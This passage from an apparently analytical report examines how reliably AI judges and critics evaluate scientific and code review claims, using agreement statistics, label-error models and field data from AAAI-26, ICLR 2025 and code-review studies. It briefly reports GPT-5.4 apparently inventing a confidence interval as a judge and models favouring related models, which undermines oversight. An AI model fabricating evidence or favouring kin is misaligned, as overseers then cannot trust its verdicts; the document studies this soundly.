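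Claude Opus 4.7 matched the first expert's correctness label 87.9% of the time, while the second expert matched it 85.8% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that AI judges agree with people nearly as often as people agree with each other, and they use this to justify the judge in their benchmark.

Percent agreement is a poor test of an AI judge because most of the claims are correct. Both experts accepted 743 of the 908 claims, both rejected 36, and they split on 129. Of their 1,816 labels, 1,615 are "correct", so a judge that always answered "correct" without reading the paper would match 88.9% of them.

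| Judge | Match with first expert | Match with second expert | Average | Errors where the experts agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "correct" | not published | not published | 88.9% | 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 87.9% | 85.3% | 86.6% | about 57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.0% | 82.4% | 82.2% | about 97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5% | 82.9% | 82.2% | about 97 |

The last column can be calculated from the others. The experts split on 129 claims, and on each of these a judge disagrees with exactly one of them. The judge's other disagreements come in pairs, because contradicting two experts who agree counts as a disagreement with each. GPT-5.4's percentages correspond to 163 disagreements with one expert and 160 with the other, so it contradicts both experts on (163 + 160 − 129) / 2 = 97 claims.

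Accepting every claim scores higher than all three models on both measures. It also scores higher than the experts, who matched each other only 85.8% of the time. A judge has to reject some claims to be useful, and each mistaken rejection loses a match that accepting every claim would have gained. The lower scores therefore don't show that the experts or the models are worse judges than a constant answer.

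In the description of the test, correctness is scored only on the 779 claims where the experts agreed, but the results table lists all 908. The table must be right, because Claude Opus 4.7 matched the two experts at different rates, which would be impossible on claims where they agreed. Always answering "correct" would score 95.4% on the 779 claims alone.

The models do slightly better in this comparison on AI-written claims, the kind they have to judge for the benchmark. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the first expert 88.2% of the time on these claims, while the constant answer would match 86.5% of both experts' labels. The difference is small, and the two figures are based on slightly different sets of labels.

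Kim and colleagues report AC1 for the AI judges but not kappa, which can be estimated from AC1 using the formulas for the two coefficients. Allowing for rounding, no model's kappa with either expert is above about 0.3, and some may be close to zero. The experts' kappa with each other is 0.28. The AI judges may therefore agree with the experts about as much as the experts agree with each other, but that is a low standard, and the published figures are also consistent with lower agreement.

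The models also had to predict how the two experts would jointly judge each claim, with ten possible outcomes. Claude Opus 4.7 was right 44.3% of the time, GPT-5.4 30.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 29.0%. All three beat random guessing, which would score 10%. Always predicting the most common outcome, in which both experts accept the claim but disagree about its importance, would score 32.8%, and only Claude Opus 4.7 did better than that.

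### How many wrong claims a judge catches

For a developer who wants to remove false claims, the share that a judge catches matters more than its overall agreement. The main results don't include this figure, but an analysis of GPT-5.4's errors allows an estimate. GPT-5.4 caught 23 (64%) of the 36 claims that both experts rejected and accepted the other 13. It also rejected 41 of the 743 claims that both experts accepted.

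On these counts, GPT-5.4 is a far better checker than a judge that accepts every claim and so catches no errors. Most of GPT-5.4's rejections were still mistaken (41 of 64), because sound claims far outnumbered unsound ones. But the counts are doubtful, because they add up to 54 errors, while the agreement figures imply about 97. If the other 43 errors were all mistaken rejections, nearly four in five of GPT-5.4's rejections would be wrong.

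The mistaken rejections have a common cause, which is that GPT-5.4 dismissed a whole criticism when something in the paper answered part of it. One human reviewer had asked for the number of patients behind each analysis to be reported "in a consistent manner". GPT-5.4 marked this criticism incorrect, saying that the manuscript usually reports the number. Both experts accepted the reviewer's criticism, because a number that is only usually reported is not reported consistently. Kim and colleagues suggest that a judge should split such a claim into parts and check each one, which is close to what MetaCritique does.

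When GPT-5.4 wrongly accepted a claim, technical language often seems to have persuaded it. A Gemini reviewer objected that a paper had estimated correlations from relative abundances, which it called mathematically impossible because of a known "identifiability problem". The problem exists, but both experts rejected the claim because the paper's method deals with the problem. GPT-5.4 also accepted what appears to be the claim about the missing correction in the paper on air quality in China, but it gave unrelated reasons, citing inconsistent figures for ageing and a confidence interval whose lower bound was above its upper bound. Kim and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.4 made the interval up.

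They also conclude that GPT-5.4 is stricter with human-written claims than with AI-written ones, since 29 of its 41 mistaken rejections concerned human claims and 10 of its 13 mistaken acceptances concerned AI claims. This argument is much weaker when the errors are compared with the number of claims GPT-5.4 could have misjudged. It wrongly rejected 6.2% of the 470 human claims and 4.4% of the 273 AI claims that the experts had jointly accepted, and it wrongly accepted 3 of 11 bad human claims and 10 of 25 bad AI claims. Differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

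Errors also spread from one claim to the next, because the judge handled all the reviews of a paper in one session. For one paper on a silicon light source, the file of human reviews seems to have included comments on a different paper. GPT-5.4 correctly identified the mismatch, but then also attributed later comments about the light source to a different paper. Judging each claim in a fresh session would prevent this, but the model would have to reread the paper for each claim.

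### A more lenient standard

The models and the scientists worked from different instructions. The scientists had to mark a claim "Not Correct" if they had any slight doubt about it, while the models were to do so only if the main point was wrong. The models also had to argue against their own verdict. Their instructions let them change "Not Correct" to "Correct" if the counterargument was convincing, but did not provide for the reverse. For importance, the models were told to count any criticism that would genuinely improve the paper as significant.

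The effect shows up in the benchmark, where the AI judge applies the scientists' three tests to each claim. Three models from the original study also appear in the benchmark, with new reviews.

| Critic | Claims that passed, by the scientists' ratings | Claims that passed, by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 60.0% | 88.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 75.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 50.2% | 53.4% |

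The ranking stayed the same under the AI judge, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini 3.0 Pro grew from about 10 points to more than 35. The two columns describe different reviews and slightly different sets of papers, but the reviewers' software and instructions had barely changed, so most of the shift probably comes from the judge. A judge that is equally lenient to every model can still be used to compare them, but one that adds 29 points to one critic's score and 3 to another's distorts the comparison.

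Favouritism towards a related model could produce such a pattern, and Kim and colleagues advise caution when judge and critic belong to the same family. Their own check is inconclusive. GPT-5.4 matched the first expert more often on claims by GPT-5.2 than on AI claims in general (90.0% against 85.3%), while Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched less often on claims from their own families. With only about 110 claims per family, these differences may be noise. Agreement with the expert is also the wrong measure, since a judge that is too lenient towards related models will still often be right when most of their claims are true. It would be more useful to compare how often the judge accepts bad claims from related and unrelated critics.

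### Judges that make the same mistakes

Asking several models and trusting them when they agree may not make up for an unreliable judge, because the three models agreed with one another more than with people, especially on importance. Two models gave the same importance label 85 to 89% of the time, compared with 54 to 65% for a model and an expert and 60% for two experts.

Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 agreed on importance 89.3% of the time, but each matched the first expert only about 57% of the time. If these percentages cover the same claims, the expert had chosen a different label in more than a third of the cases where the two models agreed. Kim and colleagues infer that the models share a standard that differs from the experts', and note that there is no evidence showing which standard is better. Part of the difference may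 come from the instructions, which were identical for all three models and more specific than the scientists'.

The published correctness figures allow a rough count of shared errors. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each made about 97 errors on the 779 claims where the experts agreed. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 12 of those claims (97 × 97 / 779). But the two models gave different labels on only 102 of all 908 claims, so they must have shared at least (97 + 97 − 102) / 2 = 46 errors. By the same reasoning, Gemini shared at least 41 of Claude Opus 4.7's 57 errors, compared with about 7 if their errors were independent.

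A majority vote among the three models would repeat every error that two of them share, so it would make at least 46 errors on these claims, still more than the 36 from answering "correct" every time. Some of the shared errors may actually be the experts' mistakes, since two scientists can also be wrong together. Others probably occur because some claims are hard for anyone to check. In either case, the second model's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

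*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same tendency more generally. The researchers measured the similarity of two models by how much their mistakes overlap, adjusting for chance because two accurate models will often agree simply by both being right. Models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, so choosing a judge from another company does not guarantee a neutral one. Mistakes also became more alike as models became more capable. If that trend continues, better judges will make fewer errors but share more of those that remain. Like the study of shared errors by Hossain and colleagues, this work concerns judges of model outputs in general.

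AI critics also resemble one another. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to compare each claim in one review with each claim in another review of the same paper, and counted a pair as similar if both claims made the same criticism of the same part of the paper. About 21% of pairs from two different AI reviewers were similar, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers. The researchers corrected these figures for GPT-5.4's error rate, using a method described in the section on label error.

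The sevenfold difference exaggerates the contrast. Human reviews are about twice as long and include minor points, so most pairs of human claims have little chance of matching. Multiplying each rate by the average length of a review gives a fairer comparison. A claim by one AI reviewer had roughly 0.9 matches in another AI review, still three times the roughly 0.3 matches that a human claim had in another human review. This overlap alone does not prove shared error, because two critics can make the same true criticism. But with this much overlap, a developer should not treat a criticism as confirmed just because a second AI reviewer also raised it.

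Adding judges helps much more when their errors are independent. Suppose that 85% of a critic's claims are true, and that a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. Then 5.3% of the claims that one judge accepts are false. If three such judges make independent errors, 0.6% of the claims that all three accept are false. If they make exactly the same errors, the share stays at 5.3%, however many judges the developer adds. Real judges fall somewhere between these two cases, and the shared errors described above suggest that their errors are far from independent.

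Disagreement between AI judges is more informative than agreement, because at least one judge must be wrong if the claim has a definite answer. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disagreed on 102 of the 908 claims, few enough for experts to check by hand. The experts would also need to check a random sample of the other 806 claims, because those include the 46 or more that both models got wrong.

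## AI critiques in peer review and code review in practice

Conferences and software companies now send AI critiques to very large numbers of people, who decide whether to act on them. These decisions are far more plentiful than expert labels, but they are an imperfect measure of how often the critiques are right, because people also act on critiques or ignore them for reasons that have little to do with whether they are correct.

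### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest trial in peer review took place at AAAI-26, an AI conference whose reviewing ran from August to November 2025. Each of the 22,977 main-track papers in full review received an AI review, clearly labelled as such, and at least two human reviews (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, 2026). The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations, and senior committee members were responsible for removing harmful content (AAAI, *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program*, 2025).

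GPT-5 first examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in turn. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. The whole job took less than a day and cost less than a dollar per paper.

Authors and committee members could rate any review they had received or seen, AI or human, by agreeing or disagreeing with statements on a scale from −2 to 2. The organisers received 5,834 responses, of which 2,009 were about AI reviews. They report no response rate, but each response covers one review, so people rated at most 9% of the AI reviews. Authors supplied only 575 of these ratings, about one for every 40 papers.

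Respondents rated the AI reviews higher than the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents rated the AI reviews worse on the other three: overemphasis on minor issues (by 0.38 points), technical errors in the review itself (0.22), and wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

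A review with more claims can find more errors in the work and also make more mistakes of its own, even if the share of correct claims is the same. Ratings of whole reviews therefore cannot show whether an AI-written claim is more or less likely to be right than a human one.

The overall comparison also combines ratings from authors and committee members. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews. If authors rate reviews more harshly in general, which is plausible when many have just had a paper rejected, this lowers the average for human reviews more and exaggerates the AI advantage. Biswas and colleagues also compared the ratings within each group, which avoids this problem, and found consistently larger differences among authors than among committee members.

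About 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful, and 20% did not. Among committee members, 47% agreed that the AI review had found problems a human would have struggled to catch, and 49% agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper. If that is accurate, the claims in the AI reviews, whether true or false, probably had limited effect on decisions.

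### Errors in the AAAI-26 reviews

Respondents also left 320 usable written comments, which GPT-5.4 sorted into themes. The most common complaint about the AI reviews was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. Respondents also complained that the reviews dwelt on minor issues, were too long, misread the paper or showed a shallow understanding of the field. Some of the misreadings involved equations and tables. The organisers had seen this problem in early tests and had given GPT-5 a text version of each paper alongside the PDF, but this evidently did not solve the problem completely.

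Biswas and colleagues ran a detector of invented references on 100 of the AI reviews, which contained 1,356 citations, and looked up the ten it flagged. All ten works existed, and the only mistake was a wrong conference name. The AI reviews therefore seem to have invented very few references, though the check did not cover whether the cited works supported the criticisms.

To measure how many faults the system finds, the researchers had GPT-5.4 plant 783 errors in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference. The review system identified 64% of the errors, compared with 43% for a single prompt without the separate stages. Two people independently examined 35 of the planted errors. Both considered 22 worth raising in a review, both dismissed 9 as minor, and they split on 4 (89% agreement, kappa 0.74). More than a third of the 35 were therefore not worth raising in at least one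 person's view, and a reviewer that leaves out such an error may be showing good judgement.

The planted errors also show a problem with how the system selects what to report, since it left out some errors it had found. The stage that assessed significance found 53% of the significance errors, but only 45% appeared in the final reviews. Meanwhile, respondents complained that the system dwelt on minor faults.

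### A randomised trial at ICLR 2025

Every paper at AAAI-26 received an AI review, so there was no control group. An earlier trial at ICLR 2025, reported in *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025), did have one. Its system, built on the 2024 model Claude Sonnet 3.5, criticised the human reviews instead of the papers. It looked for comments that were vague, unprofessional or already answered in the paper, and sent suggestions privately to the reviewer, who could ignore them.

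The researchers randomly divided the papers into three groups, in which they selected none, half or all of the reviews for feedback. They selected 22,467 of the 44,831 reviews and sent feedback on 18,946 of those. Most of the other selected reviews needed no feedback, and the rest had feedback that failed automatic quality checks.

Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% updated their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. This 17-point difference slightly overstates the effect, because the 26.6% excludes reviews that were selected for feedback but received none. If reviewers updated those at the same rate as the control group, about 24% of all selected reviews were updated, and the effect is about 14 points.

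Claude Sonnet 3.5 also judged which suggestions the reviewers had adopted, and found 12,222 of 69,836, or about 18%. Reviewers did not necessarily consider the other 82% wrong, because nearly three quarters of those who received feedback made no substantial change to their reviews and so adopted none of it, whatever its quality. Those who updated their reviews adopted two thirds of the suggestions they received. Reviewers who submitted early were more likely to update than those who submitted close to the deadline, so adoption depended partly on how much time people had or how organised they were.

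A reviewer's adoption of a suggestion is weak evidence that the suggestion was correct, as two examples show. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of open models. The feedback pointed to a table with results for Llama 2, and the reviewer changed the question to ask about Llama 3 on a particular data set. The reviewer may have missed the table or may have meant Llama 3 all along. Another reviewer had complained that a paper did not go beyond image classification. The feedback suggested two questions to ask the authors about other visual tasks, and the reviewer copied both into the review word for word. The questions may have been useful, but they made no claims that could be checked for correctness.

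Most of the feedback resembled the second example. The system could flag something a reviewer had overlooked only if it was certain and could quote the passage, so it rarely did. The adoption rate therefore mostly measures how willing reviewers were to make vague comments more specific.

These revisions seem to have improved the reviews. Two AI researchers compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. The sample contained only reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the result applies to heavy use of the feedback. Across all selected reviews, including those that nobody changed, feedback increased the average length by about 14 words. Authors' replies to these reviews were 6% longer. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of papers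 with none, a difference that was not statistically significant.

### OpenAI's code reviewer

Software teams usually review a proposed change, called a pull request, before adding it to a project. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI reviewer that OpenAI trained as part of its Codex coding models. OpenAI uses it on all its own pull requests, and by October 2025 it was also reviewing more than 100,000 external ones a day. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code, whereas CriticGPT, OpenAI's earlier critic, worked on simpler tasks.

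Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the comments from OpenAI's code reviewer. More than 80% of users' reactions to the comments were positive, although reacting was optional. OpenAI also had people assess comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. When GPT-5 could see only the proposed change, it found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. The version of GPT-5 trained for code review made fewer incorrect or unimportant comments.

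OpenAI deliberately accepted some missed bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop using a reviewer that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

A comment is worth making if this is positive. With p for the probability that the comment is correct, S for the cost saved, V for the cost of checking and F for the cost of a false alarm, the condition is

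p > (V + F) / (S + F)

Suppose that a comment takes 5 minutes to check and a false alarm wastes another 10. If catching a real bug saves an hour later, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right (15/70). If catching it saves only 10 minutes, the chance must be above 75% (15/20). These times are invented, but they show why no single level of precision is right for every comment. Trębacz and colleagues add that a correct comment about style can have negative value, for example when it points out a typo in a private research notebook.

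They consider more false alarms acceptable in training, where missed errors matter more and false alarms don't take up programmers' time. They warn that a single model used as both the training reward and the deployed reviewer may fail in both roles. For instance, a code generator rewarded by an oversensitive reviewer might become too cautious.

The reviewer also checks code written by Codex. It comments on 36% of pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments lead to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human-written pull requests. Trębacz and colleagues regard the reviewer as similarly effective on both. The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer is right less often about that code, or that people put less effort into fixing code they did not write. If Codex misses the same fault when writing and when reviewing, it makes no comment, so the fault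 does not affect the share of comments that lead to a change.

### Comments in open-source projects

In an independent study, *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) collected 54,713 review comments by three AI tools in 341 public Python projects on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They counted a comment as resolved if somebody had marked its discussion thread as resolved. The last column of the table gives the share of resolved comments that concerned functional defects, where something was missing or did not work properly.

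| Tool | Comments | Resolved | Functional defects among resolved comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot | 45,668 | 72.9% | 18.1% |
| Cursor | 6,778 | 67.2% | 88.0% |
| Codex | 2,267 | 54.8% | 88.6% |

Copilot has the highest resolution rate, but its resolved comments were much more often about documentation or alternative ways of writing the code than the other tools' were. Such suggestions may be easier to accept than bug reports, which the programmer has to investigate. The tools also commented on different pull requests. The table therefore does not show that Copilot's comments were more often correct.

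To find out why comments remained unresolved, the researchers read 470 threads in which a developer had replied. In 67 of these (14%), the developer said the comment was wrong, and in another 12 the tool had missed a fix that was already there. One developer pointed out that the check the tool recommended was four lines above. In 112 threads, the developer said the code was intentional. In some of these the comment was false, and in others the tool lacked information about the project's needs. In the largest group, 114 threads, the developer had accepted the comment without marking the thread as resolved.

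Two researchers classified a sample of these threads with high agreement (kappa = 0.85). But they classified what the developers had said, which is easier than judging whether a comment was correct. The developers could also be wrong, especially when they replied only that they did not think there was a bug.

The 14% cannot be applied to all the comments, because only 1,056 of the 15,652 unresolved comments had any reply, and people may be more likely to reply when a comment is annoying or interesting. The 67 comments that developers called wrong are about one in 800 of all comments. If every unresolved comment were wrong, the share would be 29%, and some of the resolved ones may be wrong too. The share of false comments therefore remains almost entirely unknown.

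*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects and found that related code changes were more common when people reviewed human-written code than in conversations involving AI tools. This could mean that human comments are better, but it could also be because colleagues are harder to ignore than software.

### Acceptance as a measure of correctness

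The share of comments that people act on depends on how they treat true and false ones:

acceptance rate = t × a + (1 − t) × b

Here t is the share of comments that are true, a is the share of true comments that people act on, and b is the share of false comments they act on. Suppose 80% of a critic's comments are true, and people act on 60% of the true ones and 25% of the false ones. The acceptance rate is then 53%, about the same as for OpenAI's reviewer. It would also be 53% if only 50% of the comments were true but people acted on 90% of the true ones and 16% of the false ones. Working out t from the acceptance rate requires knowing a and b, and measuring these requires separate labels for which comments are true.

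People often have good reasons not to act on a true comment. In 25 of the threads that Cynthia and colleagues read, developers postponed the suggestion, and in 19 they acknowledged the point but preferred the existing trade-off. People may also act on a false comment when doing so is harmless. Adding a check for an input that can never occur takes one line, which may be less trouble than proving the check is unnecessary.

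Cynthia and colleagues found that an inline code suggestion, which the developer can apply directly, was the strongest predictor of whether a comment was resolved, and that long comments were less likely to be resolved. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) cites a study of more than 22,000 AI comments in which concrete code suggestions were also more likely to lead to changes. A ready-made fix may make a comment more accurate by forcing the critic to be specific, but it also makes a mistaken comment easier to accept.

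Acceptance rates also vary widely between settings. Goldman and colleagues, whom Cynthia and colleagues cite, found that 60 to 70% of AI comments remained unresolved, compared with only 29% in the 341 projects. The critics may have differed in quality, but the developers' habits and the researchers' definitions of "resolved" may also have differed.

A review comment marked as resolved may describe a fault that is still there. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026) gives the example of a function that should reject zero and negative quantities but accepts −3. A programmer reformats the line, which makes the reviewer's comment appear outdated although the function behaves as before. Someone who measures acceptance by changed lines would already count the fault as fixed. A later change rejects negative numbers but still accepts zero. Another change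 fixes the fault completely, and then an edit elsewhere in the program lets zero through again.

Alenezi tested this kind of measure on 441 faults in artificial histories of small programs. A rule that treated outdated comments as resolved was wrong in 73% of the cases where the fault was still present. Because Alenezi built the histories to include such cases, the figure does not measure how often this happens in real projects.

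### What randomisation adds

A randomised trial shows what people would have done without the critiques. In the ICLR trial, 9.4% of reviewers in the control group updated their reviews without any feedback, so the researchers could subtract that rate from the apparent effect. OpenAI's 52.7% figure has no such baseline, and some programmers would probably have fixed the same problems on their own.

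Only comparisons between the randomised groups can isolate the effect of the feedback. ICLR reviewers who updated after feedback lengthened their reviews by 80 words on average, compared with 2 words for those who did not update. The feedback did not cause all of that difference, because reviewers chose whether to update, and the more diligent ones may have been more likely to do so.

The trial provides much less evidence about individual suggestions. Reviewers typically received three or four at once, and the measured effect is an average over all of them, right or wrong. Some of the outcomes could also improve even when the feedback is wrong. Misleading feedback can prompt a reviewer to write more, and an author may need a longer reply to answer a mistaken criticism than a sound one. Longer reviews and replies therefore show that the feedback changed people's behaviour, but not that it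 was correct.

Researchers could learn more by randomising which of an AI reviewer's claims are shown. A company could withhold a random half of its code reviewer's comments and see how often programmers changed the same code anyway. If a bug later appeared where a comment had been withheld, that would confirm the comment was right. The company would have to exclude serious security problems from the test. Experts would still need to label a random sample of both accepted and ignored comments, because many real faults never cause a visible failure.

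## What moderate agreement implies about label error

When two experts disagree about a claim that has a definite answer, at least one of them is wrong. In the study by Kim and colleagues, pairs of scientists disagreed on 42 of the 340 AI-written claims they both rated, so at least 42 of their 680 labels (6.2%) were wrong. The counts do not show how often both scientists were wrong about the same claim, and estimating that requires assumptions about how raters make mistakes.

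### From agreement to error rates

Suppose each rater mislabels a share e of claims, true and false alike, and the two raters' errors are independent. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

disagreement = 2e(1 − e)

If half the claims are true, the agreement expected by chance is one half, so

kappa = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²

A kappa of 0.5 then gives 1 − 2e = 0.71, so each rater is right about 85% of the time. Across the "moderate" range of 0.41 to 0.60, accuracy rises from 82% to 89%.

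The quantity 1 − 2e is also the rater's Youden index, J, which is the share of true claims the rater accepts minus the share of false claims they accept. A perfect rater has a J of 1, and one who ignores the claims' content has a J of 0.

Far more than half of the scientists' claims were true, so the formula for balanced classes doesn't apply to them, but the one for disagreement does. Setting 2e(1 − e) to 42/340 gives an e of 6.6%. A rater accepts true claims at a rate of 1 − e and false ones at a rate of e, so with t for the share that are true,

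share accepted = e + (1 − 2e) × t

The scientists accepted 86.5% of the AI-written claims on average, which implies that t is about 92%. On this estimate, about 27 of the 340 claims were false.

A single expert rejected 46 claims on average, including about 25 of the 27 false claims and 21 true ones. A claim that one expert rejects is therefore incorrect only about 55% of the time. Requiring both experts to reject a claim raises this to 94.5%, because two independent mistakes rarely fall on the same true claim. However, this rule misses about 13% of the false claims, because at least one expert accepts them.

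The same calculation for the human-written claims gives an e of 8.4% and a t of 98.5%. With these values, a lone rejection of a human reviewer's claim would be right only about one time in seven. This means either that human reviewers almost never make false claims or that the calculation's assumptions are wrong.

### What the same counts allow

The assumption that raters are equally bad at recognising true and false claims matters a great deal. The scientists' counts contain only two independent numbers, because the joint acceptances, joint rejections and splits add up to 340, but there are three unknowns: the share of true claims, the rate at which experts wrongly reject them, and the rate at which they wrongly accept false ones. The table gives solutions under three assumptions, each of which fits the counts exactly.

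| Assumption about the experts | True claims | True claims wrongly rejected | False claims wrongly accepted | Lone rejections that are right | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 92% | 6.6% | 6.6% | 55% | 0.87 |
| They only ever reject wrongly | 93% | 7.1% | 0% | 51% | 0.93 |
| They only ever accept wrongly | 75% | 0% | 46% | 100% | 0.54 |

The instruction to choose "Not Correct" on any slight doubt should have made the scientists reject too many claims, which favours the second row. But some claims concerned code or supplementary files that few reviewers open, which favours the third. A third rater for each claim would supply one more independent number, enough in principle to solve for all three unknowns, as would a sample of claims whose truth the researchers already knew.

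A third rater would not help if the raters' errors were not independent. If the two scientists had equal error rates and made their errors independently, the expected number of false claims among the 273 they both accepted would be 0.1. Suppose instead that 20 of those claims were false and both scientists had missed the same fact each time. The published counts would be the same, but each scientist would be wrong about 12.5% of the claims and would catch only a little over half of the false ones.

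Raters can also err together without sharing any misconception, because some claims are harder than others. In an extreme version, the experts label most claims perfectly and toss a coin on the rest, as in the model behind Gwet's AC1. They would split on half of the hard claims, so 42 splits imply 84 hard claims. Of the 25 joint rejections, 21 would be hard claims that both experts rejected by chance. If half the hard claims were false, one expert's rejection would be right 54% of the time and a joint rejection 58%. The second expert would then add almost nothing, though they seemed to raise reliability from 55% to 94.5%.

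Both departures mean that 6.6% is probably too low. A given amount of disagreement implies a higher average error rate when errors are concentrated on a few claims or shared between raters.

### Comparing critics

Label error makes critics look more alike than they are. If two critics differ by d in their share of true claims, the difference in the share that raters accept is

J × d

With balanced classes and a kappa of 0.5, J is 0.71, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as about 7. For the scientists' labels, the measured gap would be between 54% and 93% of the true gap, depending on which row of the table is closest to the truth.

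The number of labels needed depends less on these assumptions. When errors are independent, kappa equals J² × t(1 − t) / (p(1 − p)), where p is the share of claims that raters accept. Detecting a small gap between critics with a given confidence then takes 1/kappa times as many labels as it would with error-free labels, in all three rows. A kappa of 0.5 doubles the number of labels needed, and the scientists' kappa of 0.47 multiplies it by 2.1. Kappa therefore has a practical meaning that AC1 lacks, which is a reason to report it even when prevalence makes it low.

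Moderate agreement also affects how to spend a labeling budget. If the aim is to compare critics and there are plenty of claims, rating 680 different claims once gives about 1.5 times as much information as rating 340 claims twice (the factor is 1 + kappa). Estimating kappa still requires second ratings, but only for a sample of the claims.

The results for the study's three AI reviewers show how hard it is to compare critics of similar accuracy. Across all ratings, the scientists accepted 86.9% of GPT-5.2's claims, 84.6% of Claude Opus 4.5's and 82.6% of Gemini 3.0 Pro's, and none of the differences in correctness was statistically significant. An 80% chance of detecting the 4.3-point gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini would require about 1,100 ratings per critic if ratings were independent, or about 570 if the labels were also free of error. The study had 442 ratings for GPT-5.2 and 460 for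 Gemini, including second ratings of the same claims.

Rankings of critics with similar accuracy are unstable. Suppose 90% of one critic's claims are true and 88% of another's. With 450 error-free labels for each, the worse critic would score higher about 17% of the time. With the 6.6% label error rate, that rises to 24%.

More labels fix this problem only if raters make errors at the same rates for both critics. Suppose raters wrongly reject 6% of true claims from either critic, but accept 10% of the better critic's false claims and 50% of the worse one's, because the worse one writes more persuasively. They will accept 86% of the better critic's claims and 89% of the worse one's. The worse critic will therefore rank higher, and more labels would only make people more confident in that ranking.

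### The ceiling on a judge's measured accuracy

Researchers usually test an AI judge by comparing its verdicts with an expert's, so the expert's mistakes count against the judge. If the expert mislabels a fraction e of the claims, a perfect judge would match only 1 − e of the labels. That is 85% when classes are balanced and kappa is 0.5, and 93.4% for the AI-written claims under equal error rates. A judge that accepted all of those AI-written claims without evaluating them would match 86.5% of the labels, only about seven points less than a perfect judge.

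Label error lowers the judge's apparent ability to find false claims more. A perfect judge would reject all 27 false claims, while one expert would reject 25 of them and also 21 true ones. If that expert's 46 rejections were used as the labels, the perfect judge would seem to catch only 55% of false claims.

A judge can score above the ceiling only by making some of the same mistakes as the expert. A judge trained on expert labels could plausibly do this, so a score of 97% against labels like these would be a reason to look for shared errors. Testing only on claims where two experts agree raises the ceiling but also removes the claims that are hardest to judge.

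### Correcting for a judge's errors

If a judge's error rates are known, its verdicts can still give an unbiased estimate of how many claims are true. The method comes from a 1978 article on disease screening by Rogan and Gladen. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from the fact that a judge's acceptances come from two groups, true claims it rightly accepts and false ones it wrongly accepts. With TPR for the share of true claims it accepts and FPR for the share of false ones,

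share accepted = t × TPR + (1 − t) × FPR

and solving for t gives

t = (share accepted − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge accepts 95% of true claims and 30% of false ones. If it accepts 88.5% of one critic's claims and 75.5% of another's, correcting for the judge's errors gives 90% and 70% as the shares of claims that are true. The correction widens the gap between the critics from 13 points to 20.

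The correction divides by J, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that it becomes unstable when J is small. Uncertainty about the error rates also has a large effect. If the 30% came from a test in which the judge accepted 12 of 40 false claims, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 45%, and the second critic's corrected share would fall from 75% to 61% across that range. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty, and a way to shorten the interval by choosing how to divide the calibration labels between true and false items.

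Kim and colleagues applied this correction to GPT-5.4's counts of similar criticisms by different reviewers. On pairs of claims that people had labelled, GPT-5.4 correctly classified 87.1% of the similar pairs and 96.8% of the others, so J was 0.84. The published results imply that, before correction, GPT-5.4 classified about 20.7% of AI–AI pairs and about 6.0% of human–human pairs as similar. The correction barely changes the first figure, to 20.9%, but lowers the second to 3.4%, because false matches make up much of the total when true matches are rare. This raises the ratio between the two rates from about three and a half to about six.

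That result depends on very few errors. The 96.8% comes from 3 errors on 94 dissimilar pairs, and a fourth would have lowered the human–human figure from 3.4% to 2.2%. The labelled pairs were also unusually difficult. In 29% of the dissimilar ones, both claims criticised the same part of the paper in different ways, compared with about 9% of dissimilar human–human pairs. If GPT-5.4 made all three errors on pairs of this kind, the correction was too strong for human reviewers. Their figure would be nearer 6%, and the ratio would be under four.

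The method failed in two other applications. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) estimated one error rate on a film dataset from three labels, and three of the four corrected shares were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that found only about a fifth of the defects in conversations with a transaction agent. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The corrected estimate was zero or less, because no formula can recover the missed defects when the judge reports none.

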